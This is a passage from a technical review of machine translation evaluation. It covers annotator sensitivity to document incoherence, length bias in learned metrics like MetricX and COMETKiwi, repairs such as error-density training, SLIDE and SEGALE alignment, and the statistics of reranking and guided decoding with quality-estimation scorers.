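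When Kim and colleagues compared matched segments, they found that annotators had marked 0.15 more errors per segment in the mixed documents, a small effect in the expected direction. The 90 per cent interval, from 0.05 to 0.25, excludes zero, but the researchers still count the two settings as equivalent because they had set the margin at half an error. The annotators may have recorded a little of the incoherence, but not enough to lower the scores. Their marks also did not cluster where one system's text met another's. In both kinds of document, about half of the marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment.

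The study also ran 14 automatic metrics, and each ranked the systems the same way on coherent and mixed documents. This was almost certain for six of the metrics, which score each segment without its context and so give a translation the same score wherever it appears. Only the other eight, which use neighbouring text or whole documents, could have been affected by the mixing, and none scored the coherent documents noticeably higher.

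### Noticing incoherence and recording it

Equal scores would mean little if the mixing were too subtle to notice, so Kim and colleagues showed 102 pairs of passages to three other raters, all researchers in the field. Both passages in a pair translated the same six segments at roughly the same average quality, but one came from a single system and the other was mixed. Asked which passage read as the work of a single consistent translator, the raters picked the single-system one in 87.3 per cent of the pairs.

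Kim and colleagues conclude that people can perceive the incoherence but that ESA gives them no place to record it. Annotators see the document but can score only single segments. If one sentence is formal and the next informal, neither is wrong by itself, so an annotator has to decide which to penalize, and many might reasonably penalize neither.

The annotators did have some way to record the problem, though. Their guidelines required them to mark inconsistent terms, names and levels of formality, with a Korean example of each, and to lower the segment's score. A lack of instructions about coherence therefore does not explain why the scores stayed level.

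The annotators may also never have noticed. The three raters compared two passages side by side and answered a specific question, whereas the annotators scored one document at a time and had many other kinds of error to look for. Asking the annotators afterwards whether each document seemed to come from one translator would help distinguish the two explanations, but the scores would lack that information either way.

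Kim and colleagues found further evidence that annotators use the context of a coherent document. Scores for isolated segments explained 52 per cent of the variance in mixed-document scores, but only 20 per cent in coherent-document scores. They infer that annotators judge each segment separately when the context makes no sense.

Differences in annotator strictness are another possible explanation. In a coherent document, one annotator scores all of a system's segments, so a strict annotator lowers the system's whole result for that document. In the mixed setting, a system's segments are scattered over several documents, so differences in strictness partly cancel out. This would make the mixed scores less noisy and easier to predict, even if annotators used the context in the same way in both settings. It would also explain why every metric that the researchers compared with the human rankings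 agreed better with those from mixed documents.

The evidence on annotation time is also mixed. Annotators spent less time per segment when they saw a document on screen, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that context is a shortcut. In the older WMT data, *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* found that showing the entire document could increase the time per segment by up to 68 per cent.

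### Limits of the experiment

Some individual systems had large score changes that the averages don't show. GemTrans scored 82.8 in coherent documents and 86.5 in mixed ones, while IRB-MT fell from 85.1 to 82.2. If we count the human translator as a system, 5 of the 45 pairs changed order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.78. The lower end of its 95 per cent interval was 0.539, below the 0.667 that Kim and colleagues had required in advance.

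The researchers attribute the swaps to systems having almost equal scores. That fits some of the pairs, but IRB-MT led another system, Yolu, by 5.9 points in coherent documents and trailed it by 0.5 in mixed ones. With so few source documents, chance seems the more likely cause. If annotators had been rewarding some systems for consistency and penalising others, they should have penalised the mixed documents even more, but on average they did not.

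Agreement between annotators was low, below 0.25 in every setting on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thousands of ratings can still give a stable average, but this much noise makes rankings of similar systems unreliable. The literary texts supplied 44.6 per cent of the ratings but came from only two source documents, so the evidence is most limited for the kind of text where voice and continuity probably matter most.

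The experiment also covers only one language pair and one kind of incoherence. Mixing makes formality, terms and names inconsistent but doesn't change the content or order of the sentences. It doesn't add errors at a specific place in the text, such as a "he" that should be "she", which may be easier to mark. Inconsistency should be especially easy to detect in Korean, so scores in other languages may well fail to reflect it too, but Kim and colleagues accept that this needs testing. They also leave open whether MQM would work better with explicit categories for errors that span sentences.

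### What agreement with these ratings can establish

If the result holds more widely, a metric can agree closely with human ratings of long text and still miss part of what makes it good. The best LLM judges agreed well with human ratings of paragraphs at WMT in 2026, but a judge that ignored changes in formality between paragraphs might have done just as well. A metric trained on such ratings is also unlikely to learn about these changes.

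This problem does not affect Zhang and colleagues' finding of length bias, because their experiment did not need human scores for whole documents. Paragraph ratings can still show whether a metric is accurate on paragraphs, but they are limited in what they can establish about whole documents.

### Asking for a judgment of the whole text

Newer rating methods mostly refine the scoring of segments. Contrastive ESA shows annotators several translations side by side, which might make inconsistency easier to notice. *Contrastive ESA* reports that in an English–Japanese trial, the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20.0 points with one translation on screen to 17.0 with three. However, the annotators still score each segment. WMT's 2026 ratings contain 561,481 error marks, but *In the Blind* (2026) notes that none has a category, so researchers can't simply count how many concern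 consistency. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), Popov, Negodin and colleagues have expert translators categorise errors and rate accuracy and fluency separately, but again for each segment.

Kim examined and then simplified a method in which annotators classify each sentence by how much context it needs and choose the three most relevant of nine translation skills, such as consistent reference and logical connection. Three professional translators agreed only moderately on the context, averaging 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim also estimates that document-level evaluation contributes about 10 per cent to overall quality scores. If so, even a method that captured it perfectly would change most scores only modestly.

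*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to having readers judge the whole text. Fifteen keen readers compared published human translations of 15 recent novels with machine translations into English. They read about 8,000 words of each version without interruption before choosing one. At least a day later, they compared the same text in chunks of about 300 words.

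The readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 whole-excerpt comparisons, too few to rule out chance, and in 522 of 772 chunk comparisons, a statistically significant majority. The two readers of each book chose the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books, but they agreed on 63.7 per cent of the chunks. Some of this disagreement may reflect taste rather than error. Readers' beliefs about which version was human may also have influenced their preferences, since they thought their preferred version was the human one in 28 of 30 comparisons but correctly identified the machine translation only 17 times.

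These results show why whole-document judgments are scarce. If readers really prefer the human version 63 per cent of the time, a study would need about 110 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. The 30 comparisons and the chunk ratings together cost about $4,000. At the same rate, 110 comparisons would cost over $14,000 and cover a single pair of translations per book.

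Ferstler and colleagues also scored the chunks with COMETKiwi, MetricX QE and an LLM judge, and all three rated the machine translations above the human ones. MetricX gave the machine translations an average of 8.35 penalty points, against 8.66 for the human versions. It also rated them better when paragraphs were scored separately and the results averaged (5.18 against 5.67), so the length of the chunks does not explain its disagreement with the readers. They might disagree because the readers judged how the English read, while MetricX and COMETKiwi were trained on ratings of translation quality in which faithfulness to the source counts heavily.

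## Attempts to repair the metrics and what they show about the cause

If one fault makes a metric score long texts too low, fixing it should shrink the bias, so a repair can also test the suspected cause. Researchers have changed what the metrics learn to predict, which examples they learn from, and how much text they score at once. Most of these repairs change several things together, so an improvement doesn't always show which fault caused the bias.

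### Changing what the metric predicts

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the bias. They grouped translations with human MQM ratings into passages of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. As the passages got longer, the share with no errors shrank, and MetricX-24 QE predicted a perfect score less often. Fewer of the long passages really were perfect, so this comparison can't show a bias on its own. The bias appears only in the experiment with growing error-free passages, where the scores should have stayed level. The grouped passages also only approximate the training data, since most of the ratings that MetricX-24 learned from are for single sentences.

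If the metric lacks long perfect examples, one repair is to add them to its training data. Google had already done this for the public MetricX-24, using synthetic perfect translations several sentences long. Zhang and colleagues used public models to test the effect of model size. If they also used one for the growing passages, its scores fell by 4 to 8 points despite the added examples. There may have been too few of these examples, or they may have differed too much from real translations.

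#### Larger models

A small model might fail to separate length from quality where a larger one would succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the three public sizes of MetricX-24 on the pairs of shorter and longer translations from their earlier experiment. The table shows how often each size rated the shorter translation better, averaged over ten languages. An unbiased metric should rate the shorter one better half the time.

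| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| XL | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| XXL | 54.7% | 51.1% |
| MetricX-24 QE in the main experiment | 56.0% | 51.7% |

The preference for short translations rises slightly with model size, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably reduce the bias. The last row should match one of the other three but doesn't. Its results for individual languages are closest to XL's, but its averages are 2.2 and 1.2 points higher. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is almost as large as the differences between model sizes.

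With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, chance alone could also move an average by about 3 points. The test makes a large benefit from size unlikely but can't exclude a small one. Translations into English showed almost no bias at any size, so there was little to remove. Repeating the test on growing passages would be more informative, because a shortage of long perfect examples should matter most there. If shrinkage causes the drop on those passages, a better model should help somewhat, because it would have clearer evidence about each text and rely less on the average.

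#### Dividing by length and multiplying again

Zhang and colleagues then trained a MetricX model to predict error density. They divided each human penalty by the segment's length before training, and multiplied the model's predictions by length to get ordinary penalties. For a 40-token sentence with one minor error, the training target is 1/40, or 0.025 points per token. A 200-token passage with five minor errors has the same target, 5/200. The model no longer has to learn that longer texts usually have larger penalties.

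After this change, the predictions had about the same distribution at every length, as human error densities do. In the growing passages, the bias was smaller beyond three segments.

The weak point is the final multiplication. Suppose translations average 0.025 points per token, and the model weights the evidence in the text at 0.6 and the average at 0.4, as in the earlier shrinkage example. For a perfect text, it predicts 0.4 × 0.025, or 0.01 points per token, instead of zero.

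| Perfect text | Predicted density | Penalty after multiplying by length | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence, 40 tokens | 0.01 | 0.4 | 98.4 |
| 5 sentences, 200 tokens | 0.01 | 2.0 | 92.0 |
| 10 sentences, 400 tokens | 0.01 | 4.0 | 84.0 |

These are exactly the scores that the shrinkage example gave for a model trained on total penalties. Shrinkage pulls a prediction towards the average for similar-looking texts, which also have the same length, l. Dividing by length before taking that average and multiplying afterwards therefore makes no difference:

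l × E[penalty / l, given the text] = E[penalty, given the text]

An ideal model with unlimited training data would therefore have the same bias with either target, so the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured must come from the limitations of real models. One likely limitation is poor extrapolation. The error density of a 500-token passage lies in the same range as that of a sentence, so a model can apply what it learned from sentences. The passage's total penalty may lie well outside the range of totals for sentences. Density training also gives prediction errors on long texts less weight, because it divides each squared error by l².

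The result supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the bias comes from training. But it suggests that the bias arises because the model extrapolates badly to unfamiliar lengths, and not only because it has correctly learned how rare long perfect translations are.

Another of their results suggests that several processes affect the scores. When they put a major error into the first segment, adding perfect segments changed MetricX-24 QE's scores less than it did for error-free passages. Zhang and colleagues think the strong signal from the error outweighs the effect of length. The metric may also partly average over sentences, as Deutsch and colleagues' work on paragraph-level metrics suggested. Each perfect sentence would then improve the average of a flawed passage and offset some of the length penalty.

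A developer who filters data can skip the multiplication and compare densities directly. In the example, a perfect text gets the same small error of 0.01 at every length. Reranking is harder, because multiplying by translation length favours the shorter of two candidates with the same predicted density. At 0.01 points per token, the penalty is 1.0 for a 100-token candidate and 1.2 for a 120-token one. Zhang and colleagues did not report how the retrained model handles such pairs, or how well it agrees with human ratings.

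### Training on longer examples

For WMT's 2025 evaluation, Haq, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation*, built longer training examples from existing ratings. (Their metric uses a reference, although "quality estimation" usually means scoring without one.) They joined neighbouring segments and averaged the human scores, weighting each by C, the number of characters in its source and translation:

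joint score = (C₁ × score₁ + C₂ × score₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

If a 300-character segment scores 90 and a 100-character segment scores 50, the joint score is 80. The researchers prepared examples of up to five segments, but they ran short of GPU memory and trained on at most two at a time.

The two fine-tuned models are COMET-22 and the general multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa. The table gives the correlation with human scores, averaged over translation from English into Czech, Japanese, Russian and Chinese.

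| Metric | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.283 |
| COMET-22 | 0.412 |
| COMET-22, fine-tuned on joined segments | 0.740 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on joined segments | 0.744 |

The fine-tuned models probably learned how these particular annotators and scales behave, and the longer examples probably don't account for most of the gain. Haq and colleagues made their test set the same way and from the same pool of ratings as their training set, and they acknowledge that standard benchmarks would give a clearer answer. They also didn't compare against a version of COMET-22 fine-tuned on the same ratings without joining them. On English–Russian MQM ratings, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.075 to 0.866, and one extra segment of text could hardly do that.

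The 2023 study by Deutsch and colleagues included such a comparison and found little benefit from longer examples, but its measure could not detect a penalty shared by all texts of the same length.

In principle, averaged labels could reduce length bias. The average label is about the same for joined segments as for single ones, so training on these labels should not teach a model to score longer texts lower. If scores average 90 and the model gives the evidence a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4, a perfect text gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96 at any length. Error density has the same advantage, but averaged labels don't require the final multiplication.

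Concatenation can't train a metric to detect problems that no segment score reflects. If raters gave 90 to each of two segments that differ in formality, the joined example still gets 90, the same as a consistent pair. The joined examples also include no reordered paragraphs and omit no sentences beyond those the original raters had already penalized.

### Scoring smaller pieces

Developers can also leave the metric unchanged and give it shorter inputs. The simplest method scores each sentence separately and averages the results, but it removes context and requires a matching source sentence for every translated one.

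#### Adding context without scoring it

Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur (2022), in *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics*, restore some context without retraining. Their method, called doc-COMET when applied to COMET, puts the two preceding sentences before the sentence to be scored. The encoder computes a vector for every token, so the context can affect the current sentence's vectors. The method then discards the context's vectors, averages the rest and calculates a score as usual.

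Adding context helped most where the right translation depended on an earlier sentence. German has three words for "it", and the choice depends on the gender of the noun that "it" replaces. On a test of this choice, the reference-free version of COMET ranked the correct translation first in 48.4 per cent of cases without context and 74.2 per cent with it. When the noun was in an earlier sentence, context raised accuracy from 40.9 to 72.6 per cent. COMET was trained on ratings of single sentences, so its encoder must have kept some of its ability to use longer text.

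Adding context improved agreement with human rankings of translation systems less consistently. It raised the correlation in 18 of 24 comparisons across the four metrics that Vernikos and colleagues extended, and in four of six for the reference-free COMET.

The reference-based version can't measure how well the machine's sentences fit together, as Vernikos and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses the preceding sentences of the human reference as context even for the machine translation. It does this because errors in the machine's own sentences lowered the average correlation from 0.659 to 0.630. The reference-free version does use the machine's own sentences, but only the previous two, so it can't detect a term that changes ten paragraphs later. The method also doesn't work with COMETKiwi, as Mrozinski and colleagues point out, because that model reduces the whole input to a single vector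 and leaves no separate token vectors to discard.

#### Sliding windows

*SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) applies an unmodified QE model to blocks of several sentences. It moves a fixed-size window through the document, scores the text inside the window at each position, and averages the scores. This ranked translation systems significantly more accurately than scoring single sentences, and in some cases the QE model did as well as reference-based metrics. Raunak and colleagues suggest that the surrounding source text can resolve some of the same ambiguities that a reference does.

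The method has two settings, the number of sentences in the window and the step, which is how many sentences the window moves each time. With a window of seven sentences and a step of seven, a 20-sentence document gives two full windows and one with six sentences. With a step of one, it gives 14 overlapping windows. The first and last sentences each appear in one window, while sentences 7 to 14 each appear in seven, so an error in the middle counts more than the same error at the start.

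Windows keep each input within the model's limit unless sentences are unusually long. They also make scores more comparable between long documents, but they don't remove the length bias. If the model takes 6 points off any seven-sentence window, documents of 70 and 700 sentences both lose 6 points. A two-sentence document loses less, so very short texts still have an advantage.

#### Aligning the sentences first

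Sliding windows still require the source and translation to stay aligned. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted to score translations in which a system had merged, split, omitted or invented sentences. They first tested MetricX-24 on whole documents of up to 1,024 tokens, with one or two sentences deleted from one side. The metric had limited sensitivity to the missing or extra text, even though the full text fit into its input.

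SEGALE first uses a standard tool to split the translation into sentences. The program Vecalign then matches them to the source by comparing vectors that represent their meaning, and can match one sentence to several. An existing metric scores each matched block, and SEGALE averages the scores. A sentence without a counterpart gets the worst possible score, 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX. SEGALE also reports the share of unmatched sentences, called the null-alignment (NA) ratio.

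Vecalign applies a penalty for leaving a sentence unmatched. If the penalty is too high, it pairs unrelated sentences, and if it is too low, it rejects good pairs. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps until the share of unmatched sentences exceeds a limit or the remaining matches look suspiciously good. It then returns to the previous penalty.

Wang and colleagues tested SEGALE on the WMT24 data after hiding the sentence boundaries in the translations. They also made versions with 10 per cent of the sentences missing, with 10 per cent extra, or with some neighbouring source sentences merged. They compared SEGALE with mwerSegmenter, an older tool that divides a translation by matching its words to a reference. The table gives rank correlations between COMETKiwi scores and human scores.

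| Documents | Correct alignment | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.255 |
| Sentences missing | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Extra sentences | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.321 |
| Source sentences merged | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.233 |

SEGALE comes close to the correct alignment in every row, while mwerSegmenter does much worse when sentences are missing. But the results in the second and third rows partly reflect how Wang and colleagues designed the test. Nobody had rated the damaged documents, so the researchers assigned a penalty of 25 for each missing or extra sentence in place of a human rating. SEGALE also gives such sentences the worst score, so its agreement with the assigned scores improves whenever it finds one. This probably explains why even the correct alignment correlates better with the scores of damaged documents than with those of intact ones. The original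 and merged documents are fairer tests because they use only human ratings.

SEGALE also misses many omissions. With 10 per cent of the sentences missing, its NA ratio was 5.8 per cent, so it failed to flag roughly four in ten of the missing sentences.

### How a missing sentence affects the average

Suppose a translation renders four of a source's five sentences well and omits the other. A QE metric gives 95 to a good pair of sentences, 20 to an unrelated pair, and 70 to a block that combines two source sentences with a translation of only one. The table shows the document's score when the second sentence is missing and when the fourth is missing.

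| Method | Second missing | Fourth missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pair sentences in order, repeating the last translated one | 50 | 80 |
| SEGALE finds the omission | 76 | 76 |
| SEGALE merges the omitted sentence with a neighbour | 89 | 89 |

Mrozinski and colleagues used the first method to score single sentences. If the translation omits the second sentence, the method pairs source sentences two, three and four with the wrong translations, and the average score is (95 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 95) / 5, or 50. If it omits the fourth, only one pair is wrong. The score therefore depends on where the omission occurs, even if the sentences are equally important. A translator who legitimately merged two sentences would be unfairly penalized in the same way.

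When SEGALE finds the omission, the missing sentence scores 0 and the average is (4 × 95 + 0) / 5, or 76, wherever the omission occurs. If SEGALE instead joins the missing sentence's source to a neighbour, the joined block scores 70 and the average over four blocks is (3 × 95 + 70) / 4, or about 89. Focus Sentence Prompting would find no error, because it checks only the sentences in the translation.

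Averaging also makes a single omission harder to see in a longer document. In a 100-sentence document, one omission lowers the average from 95 to 94.05. The NA ratio would be 1 per cent, which a developer could easily overlook even if the missing sentence was a safety warning. For a single sentence, though, SEGALE's penalty can seem harsh. With MetricX, it is 25 points, as much as five major errors, whether the omitted sentence is a safety warning or a greeting. For long documents, a list of the unmatched sentences would be more useful than either the average or the NA ratio.

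### Splitting very long documents

SEGALE counts unmatched sentences separately, which can help show whether a low score reflects bad translation or a biased metric. Wang and colleagues used seven open-weight language models to translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For most of the models, scores fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the NA ratio rose. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM summarised the text instead of translating it. SEGALE scores aligned sentences even in the longest pieces, so longer metric inputs alone can't explain these drops. The largest Qwen2.5 model's scores were much more stable and rose slightly up to 4,000 tokens. All seven models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models handle long text.

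Developers of translation systems still split long documents to score them. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) tested Cohere's latest translation model and its competitors on a source of about 9,900 words, which each system had to translate in one request. The reference-based metric xCOMET-XL can't evaluate a document that long, so they divided the translations at segment boundaries, scored 85 segments of about 116 source words each, and averaged the results over nine target languages.

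DeepL scored 56.5 and Cohere's model 48.9, while half of the 16 systems scored between 19.3 and 21.5. An older Cohere model scored 0.0. The low, similar scores might mean that many systems left out large parts of the text. Alignment could also explain them, since merging one early paragraph might shift every later segment, as in the five-sentence example. Kocmi and colleagues don't describe how they matched segments when a translation had too few, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. An NA ratio for each system would help us tell.

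The team used LLM judges for most of its other quality tests. On 24,000 translated segments with human ratings, a judge built on GPT-5.4 ordered 51.0 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 44.9 per cent for xCOMET-XL. A judge could also have evaluated the whole document at once, but it might then have listed too few errors, as Domhan and Zhu found with earlier models.

Alignment is also used in training. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses SEGALE to match sentences when calculating a reward, because mwerSegmenter often cut sentences in the middle. Any omission that the aligner misses can then affect what a system learns as well as how developers rank it.

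### Which causes the repairs address

| Repair | Text beyond the input limit | False penalties that grow with length | Problems between sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | No | No clear benefit | No evidence | No evidence |
| Error-density training | No | Reduced, but multiplication can restore them | No | No |
| Training on joined segments | No | Possible, but untested | No | No |
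| doc-COMET | Yes, by scoring single sentences | Mostly avoided | Some, within two sentences | No |
| SLIDE | Yes | About equal for all long documents | Possible within a window | Unreliable |
| SEGALE | Yes | Mostly avoided | No, unless the underlying metric adds context | Often found |

The last three methods make long documents easier to score, but they reveal little about why metrics penalize length. They bring the metric's inputs closer to its training data, so they would help whether the problem was truncation, extrapolation or a learned average. Density training is a better test of the cause because it changes only the target and keeps the input the same.

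For the same reason, density training can't help with truncation, and none of the changes to training gives the metric human judgments of a whole document. Combining SEGALE with doc-COMET would restore two sentences of context to each aligned pair. That might detect a wrong pronoun, but a novel in which two friends address each other formally in one chapter and informally in the next could still get a high score.

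## What happens when translations are selected or trained to score well

When a developer averages a metric's scores over a test set, many of the metric's random errors cancel. But when the developer generates 32 translations of one document and keeps the highest-scoring one, those errors affect which translation is chosen. The chosen translation may be good or just overrated, so its score tends to overstate its quality. A system that learns from such scores can pick up the same errors.

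### The arithmetic of picking the highest score

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts:

score = quality + length effect + noise

Quality has a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates for one source. The length effect is whatever the metric adds or takes off because of the candidate's own length. (A penalty on source length cancels out.) Let s be the standard deviation of the score, which is the square root of the sum of the three variances. The best of 32 scores lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the average, so the expected gains are

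gain in score = 2.07 × s

gain in quality = 2.07 / s

Extra noise or a stronger length effect makes s larger, which raises the gain in score and lowers the gain in quality.

| Spread of noise | Spread of length effect | Gain in quality | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 3.58 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.15 | 3.73 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.27 |

With a noise of 1 and no length effect, half of the increase in score reflects a real improvement in quality. With a noise of 1.5 and a length effect of 1, less than a quarter does, yet the increase is 46 per cent larger. A developer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the second metric had worked better.

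A length effect of 1 is probably larger than usual. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs of similarly good translations, the learned metrics scored the shorter one better in 53 to 55 per cent of cases. If the pairs were equally good, the 55 per cent rate would mean that the length effect varies only about 0.16 times as much as the noise. With a noise of 1.5, such an effect lowers the gain in quality from 1.15 to 1.14. The bias may be much stronger in some languages. On translations from Hindi into English, MetricX-24 QE scored the shorter one better in 75.9 per cent of cases, which would make the length effect slightly larger than the noise, but that figure comes from only 116 pairs.

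In this model, selection always improves quality on average, and more candidates always help. Quality falls outright only under further conditions. One is that the candidates with the most favourable length are also worse, for example because they are short and omit content. If the length effect has a spread of ℓ and a correlation of ρ with quality, the gain in quality becomes

2.07 × (1 + ρℓ) / s

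Quality falls only if ρℓ is below −1, which requires the length effect to vary more than quality does. With ℓ = 2, ρ = −0.6 and a noise of 1, the score rises by 3.93 while quality falls by 0.22.

Quality can also fall if a metric badly overrates a rare kind of output. Suppose one candidate in 100 is garbage that always gets the top score but is 10 worse in quality than an ordinary candidate. The other candidates follow the model with a noise of 1 and no length effect. A set of two candidates rarely contains garbage, but a set of 32 does 28 per cent of the time. On average, the winner is better than an ordinary candidate by 0.19 with two candidates and by 0.31 with four. It is worse by 0.42 with 16 and by 1.69 with 32, so a test with only four candidates would make the metric look safe.

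### Reranking whole documents

Mrozinski and colleagues reranked the output of three systems translating between English and Japanese. ALMA-7B is a language model fine-tuned for translation, NLLB is a multilingual translation model, and Yaraku Translate is a system from the researchers' own company, trained on documents. After a QE scorer picked the top translation, they compared it with a human translation using three other evaluators: COMET-22, BLEURT-20 (another learned reference-based metric) and GPT-4.1 mini with the GEMBA-DA prompt.

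The researchers single out SLIDE, a sliding-window method built here on COMETKiwi, as their best learned selector. Averaged over the three systems, it raised the BLEURT score by 2.00 points with two candidates and by 5.09 with 32. Scoring each text in one pass with COMETKiwi worked about as well (5.13 points with 32 candidates), but SLIDE kept slightly more of its gain on long documents. The normal model predicts that 32 candidates bring 3.7 times the gain of two, but the actual ratio was about 2.5. Perhaps much of the benefit came from avoiding very bad candidates, which choosing between two often does already. NLLB, for instance, often kept producing text until it reached the length limit.

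#### Why the gains shrink on long texts

For the longest sources (512 to 1,024 tokens), reranking 32 candidates with SLIDE raised the BLEURT score by only 2.34 points. Mrozinski and colleagues found that reranking performance was stable up to 256 source tokens and then declined rapidly. They attribute the decline to the 512-token limit of most of the scorers and evaluators.

The selector's input limit can't fully explain why gains shrink on long texts. SLIDE avoids the limit by using windows, and the Gemma 3 judge, prompted with GEMBA-DA, can take far longer texts. Yet the judge's gain also fell, from 4.30 points overall to 1.40 on the longest sources. BLEURT, however, has a 512-token limit, so its scores may not reflect improvements later in the document. When GPT-4.1 mini was the evaluator, the Gemma judge's lead over the other selectors was greatest on long texts, as one would expect if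 the evaluators with input limits had understated its advantage.

Longer candidates may also differ less in quality. If a document has k sentences whose quality varies independently between candidates, good and bad sentences average out, and the spread of document quality shrinks to 1/√k of the spread for single sentences. If the metric's noise shrinks equally, the quality gain from picking the top-scoring of 32 candidates falls from 1.46 for one sentence to 0.46 for ten. This would reduce the gains even with a perfect metric, though probably less abruptly than the decline after 256 tokens.

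#### Whole documents or separate sentences

COMETKiwi selected better translations when it scored a document as a whole than when the researchers averaged its scores for individual sentences. With 32 candidates, the difference was 1.00 BLEURT points for both ALMA and NLLB and 0.70 for Yaraku Translate. This may not contradict the advice to keep inputs short, because the researchers paired source and translated sentences only by their order, and misalignment probably distorted many of the sentence scores. The difference was smallest for Yaraku Translate, which keeps its sentences aligned with the source.

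The document-level version of COMET-QE, an older reference-free COMET, depends on the same pairing and was among the weakest selectors. When it chose among Yaraku Translate outputs, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating of the winners rose from 70.21 with one candidate to 75.37 with eight, then fell to 74.50 with 32. BLEURT scores also fell slightly between 16 and 32 candidates.

#### A selector on which the evaluators disagree

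The clearest disagreement came from EAPrompt, which has the Gemma judge list major and minor errors. The table shows the results for ALMA-7B.

| Candidates | GPT-4.1 mini (GEMBA-DA) | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.39 | 47.77 | 72.62 |
| 2 | 49.18 | 48.31 | 72.88 |
| 4 | 50.40 | 48.64 | 72.76 |
| 8 | 51.15 | 48.76 | 72.40 |
| 16 | 51.42 | 48.71 | 71.88 |
| 32 | 51.53 | 48.57 | 71.30 |

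The translations improved steadily according to GPT-4.1 mini, while their COMET-22 scores showed a slight gain with two candidates and a loss with eight or more. The scores diverged similarly for NLLB, but Yaraku Translate's selected translations improved according to all three evaluators.

The COMET-22 column resembles the garbage example, perhaps because EAPrompt can overrate nonsensical translations. To counter this, Mrozinski and colleagues added a third category, critical errors, with a weight of 100. For NLLB with 32 candidates, this raised the COMET-22 score from 72.97 to 74.80, above the 73.72 without reranking. ALMA improved less, and its score of 71.88 was still lower than without reranking.

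Without human ratings, we can't tell which evaluator was right. GPT-4.1 mini might make some of the same mistakes as the Gemma judge, since both are prompted language models. COMET-22 is less closely related to EAPrompt, but it was trained on ratings of sentences and has a 512-token limit. The average source in the study had only 138 tokens, so the limit is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

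The evaluators also tended to give higher scores to translations chosen by scorers similar to themselves. With 32 candidates from any of the three systems, COMET-22 rated COMETKiwi's choices above those of the Gemma judge using GEMBA-DA, while GPT-4.1 mini rated the judge's choices higher. For ALMA, COMET-22 gave 77.71 to COMETKiwi's choices and 76.54 to the judge's, while GPT-4.1 mini gave them 58.15 and 60.81. Both selectors scored higher than no reranking with either evaluator, so reranking probably improved the translations, but the measured gain depends on the evaluator.

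### Guiding a translation before it is finished

Reranking can't remove an error that every candidate contains. In an example from Koneru and colleagues, an English paragraph begins with "Department of Homeland Security", and all 25 of the system's candidates begin with an incorrect German translation. The system split its probability between two correct continuations, "Inn" and "Inner", so the incorrect lower-case "inn" was more probable than either. A scorer applied at that word could have kept the error out of the paragraph.

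An unfinished translation is a different kind of distribution shift from a long one, because it can be of normal length and still be unlike any complete translation. Suppose the source is "I have not seen him" and the system has written "Ich habe ihn". This is a perfect start to "Ich habe ihn nicht gesehen", but as a complete sentence it means "I have him", which is badly wrong. A partial translation should be judged by how good its best continuation could be, which ordinary QE models have not learned to estimate.

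Koneru and colleagues designed their token classifier for this purpose, so it uses only the source and the translation so far. They adapted it from Tower 7B, the language model that also produced the translations, and trained it on WMT's MQM error annotations. Human annotators mark whole words or phrases, but an error may begin with correct letters. For example, if "played" should be "play", the token "pla" is still fine. So they labelled only the last token of each marked error as bad and ignored its other tokens in training.

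While translating, the system keeps five partial translations and considers the five most likely next tokens for each. It ranks the 25 extensions by

α × average log probability of the tokens + (1 − α) × average log probability that the tokens are good

and keeps the best ones. The weight α sets how much the translation model counts against the scorer.

On WMT's 2023 English–German paragraphs, ordinary translations scored 86.93 on xCOMET-XXL. Reranking 25 finished candidates with the QE version of xCOMET-XL raised the score to 87.79, and guiding the translation token by token raised it to 88.95. When the same paragraphs were translated one sentence at a time and rejoined for evaluation, guidance beat reranking by only 0.38 points, compared with 1.16 for whole paragraphs. The source text was the same in both tests, so the smaller gap supports the idea that reranking suffers on longer texts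 because the pool lacks good candidates.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because the study used only automatic evaluation. On the paragraphs, reranking scored slightly higher on xCOMET-XL, which is from the same family as the reranker, at 86.56 against 86.36. The guided translations did better on MetricX, which is from a different family, with 2.12 penalty points against 2.37. The token scorer was no better than existing QE models at judging finished translations. Its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.41, compared with 0.44 for a standard COMET QE model and 0.32 for Tower's own average log probability. Guidance may help, even with a somewhat weaker scorer, because it acts early enough to prevent errors. It roughly doubles translation time and requires memory for the second model.

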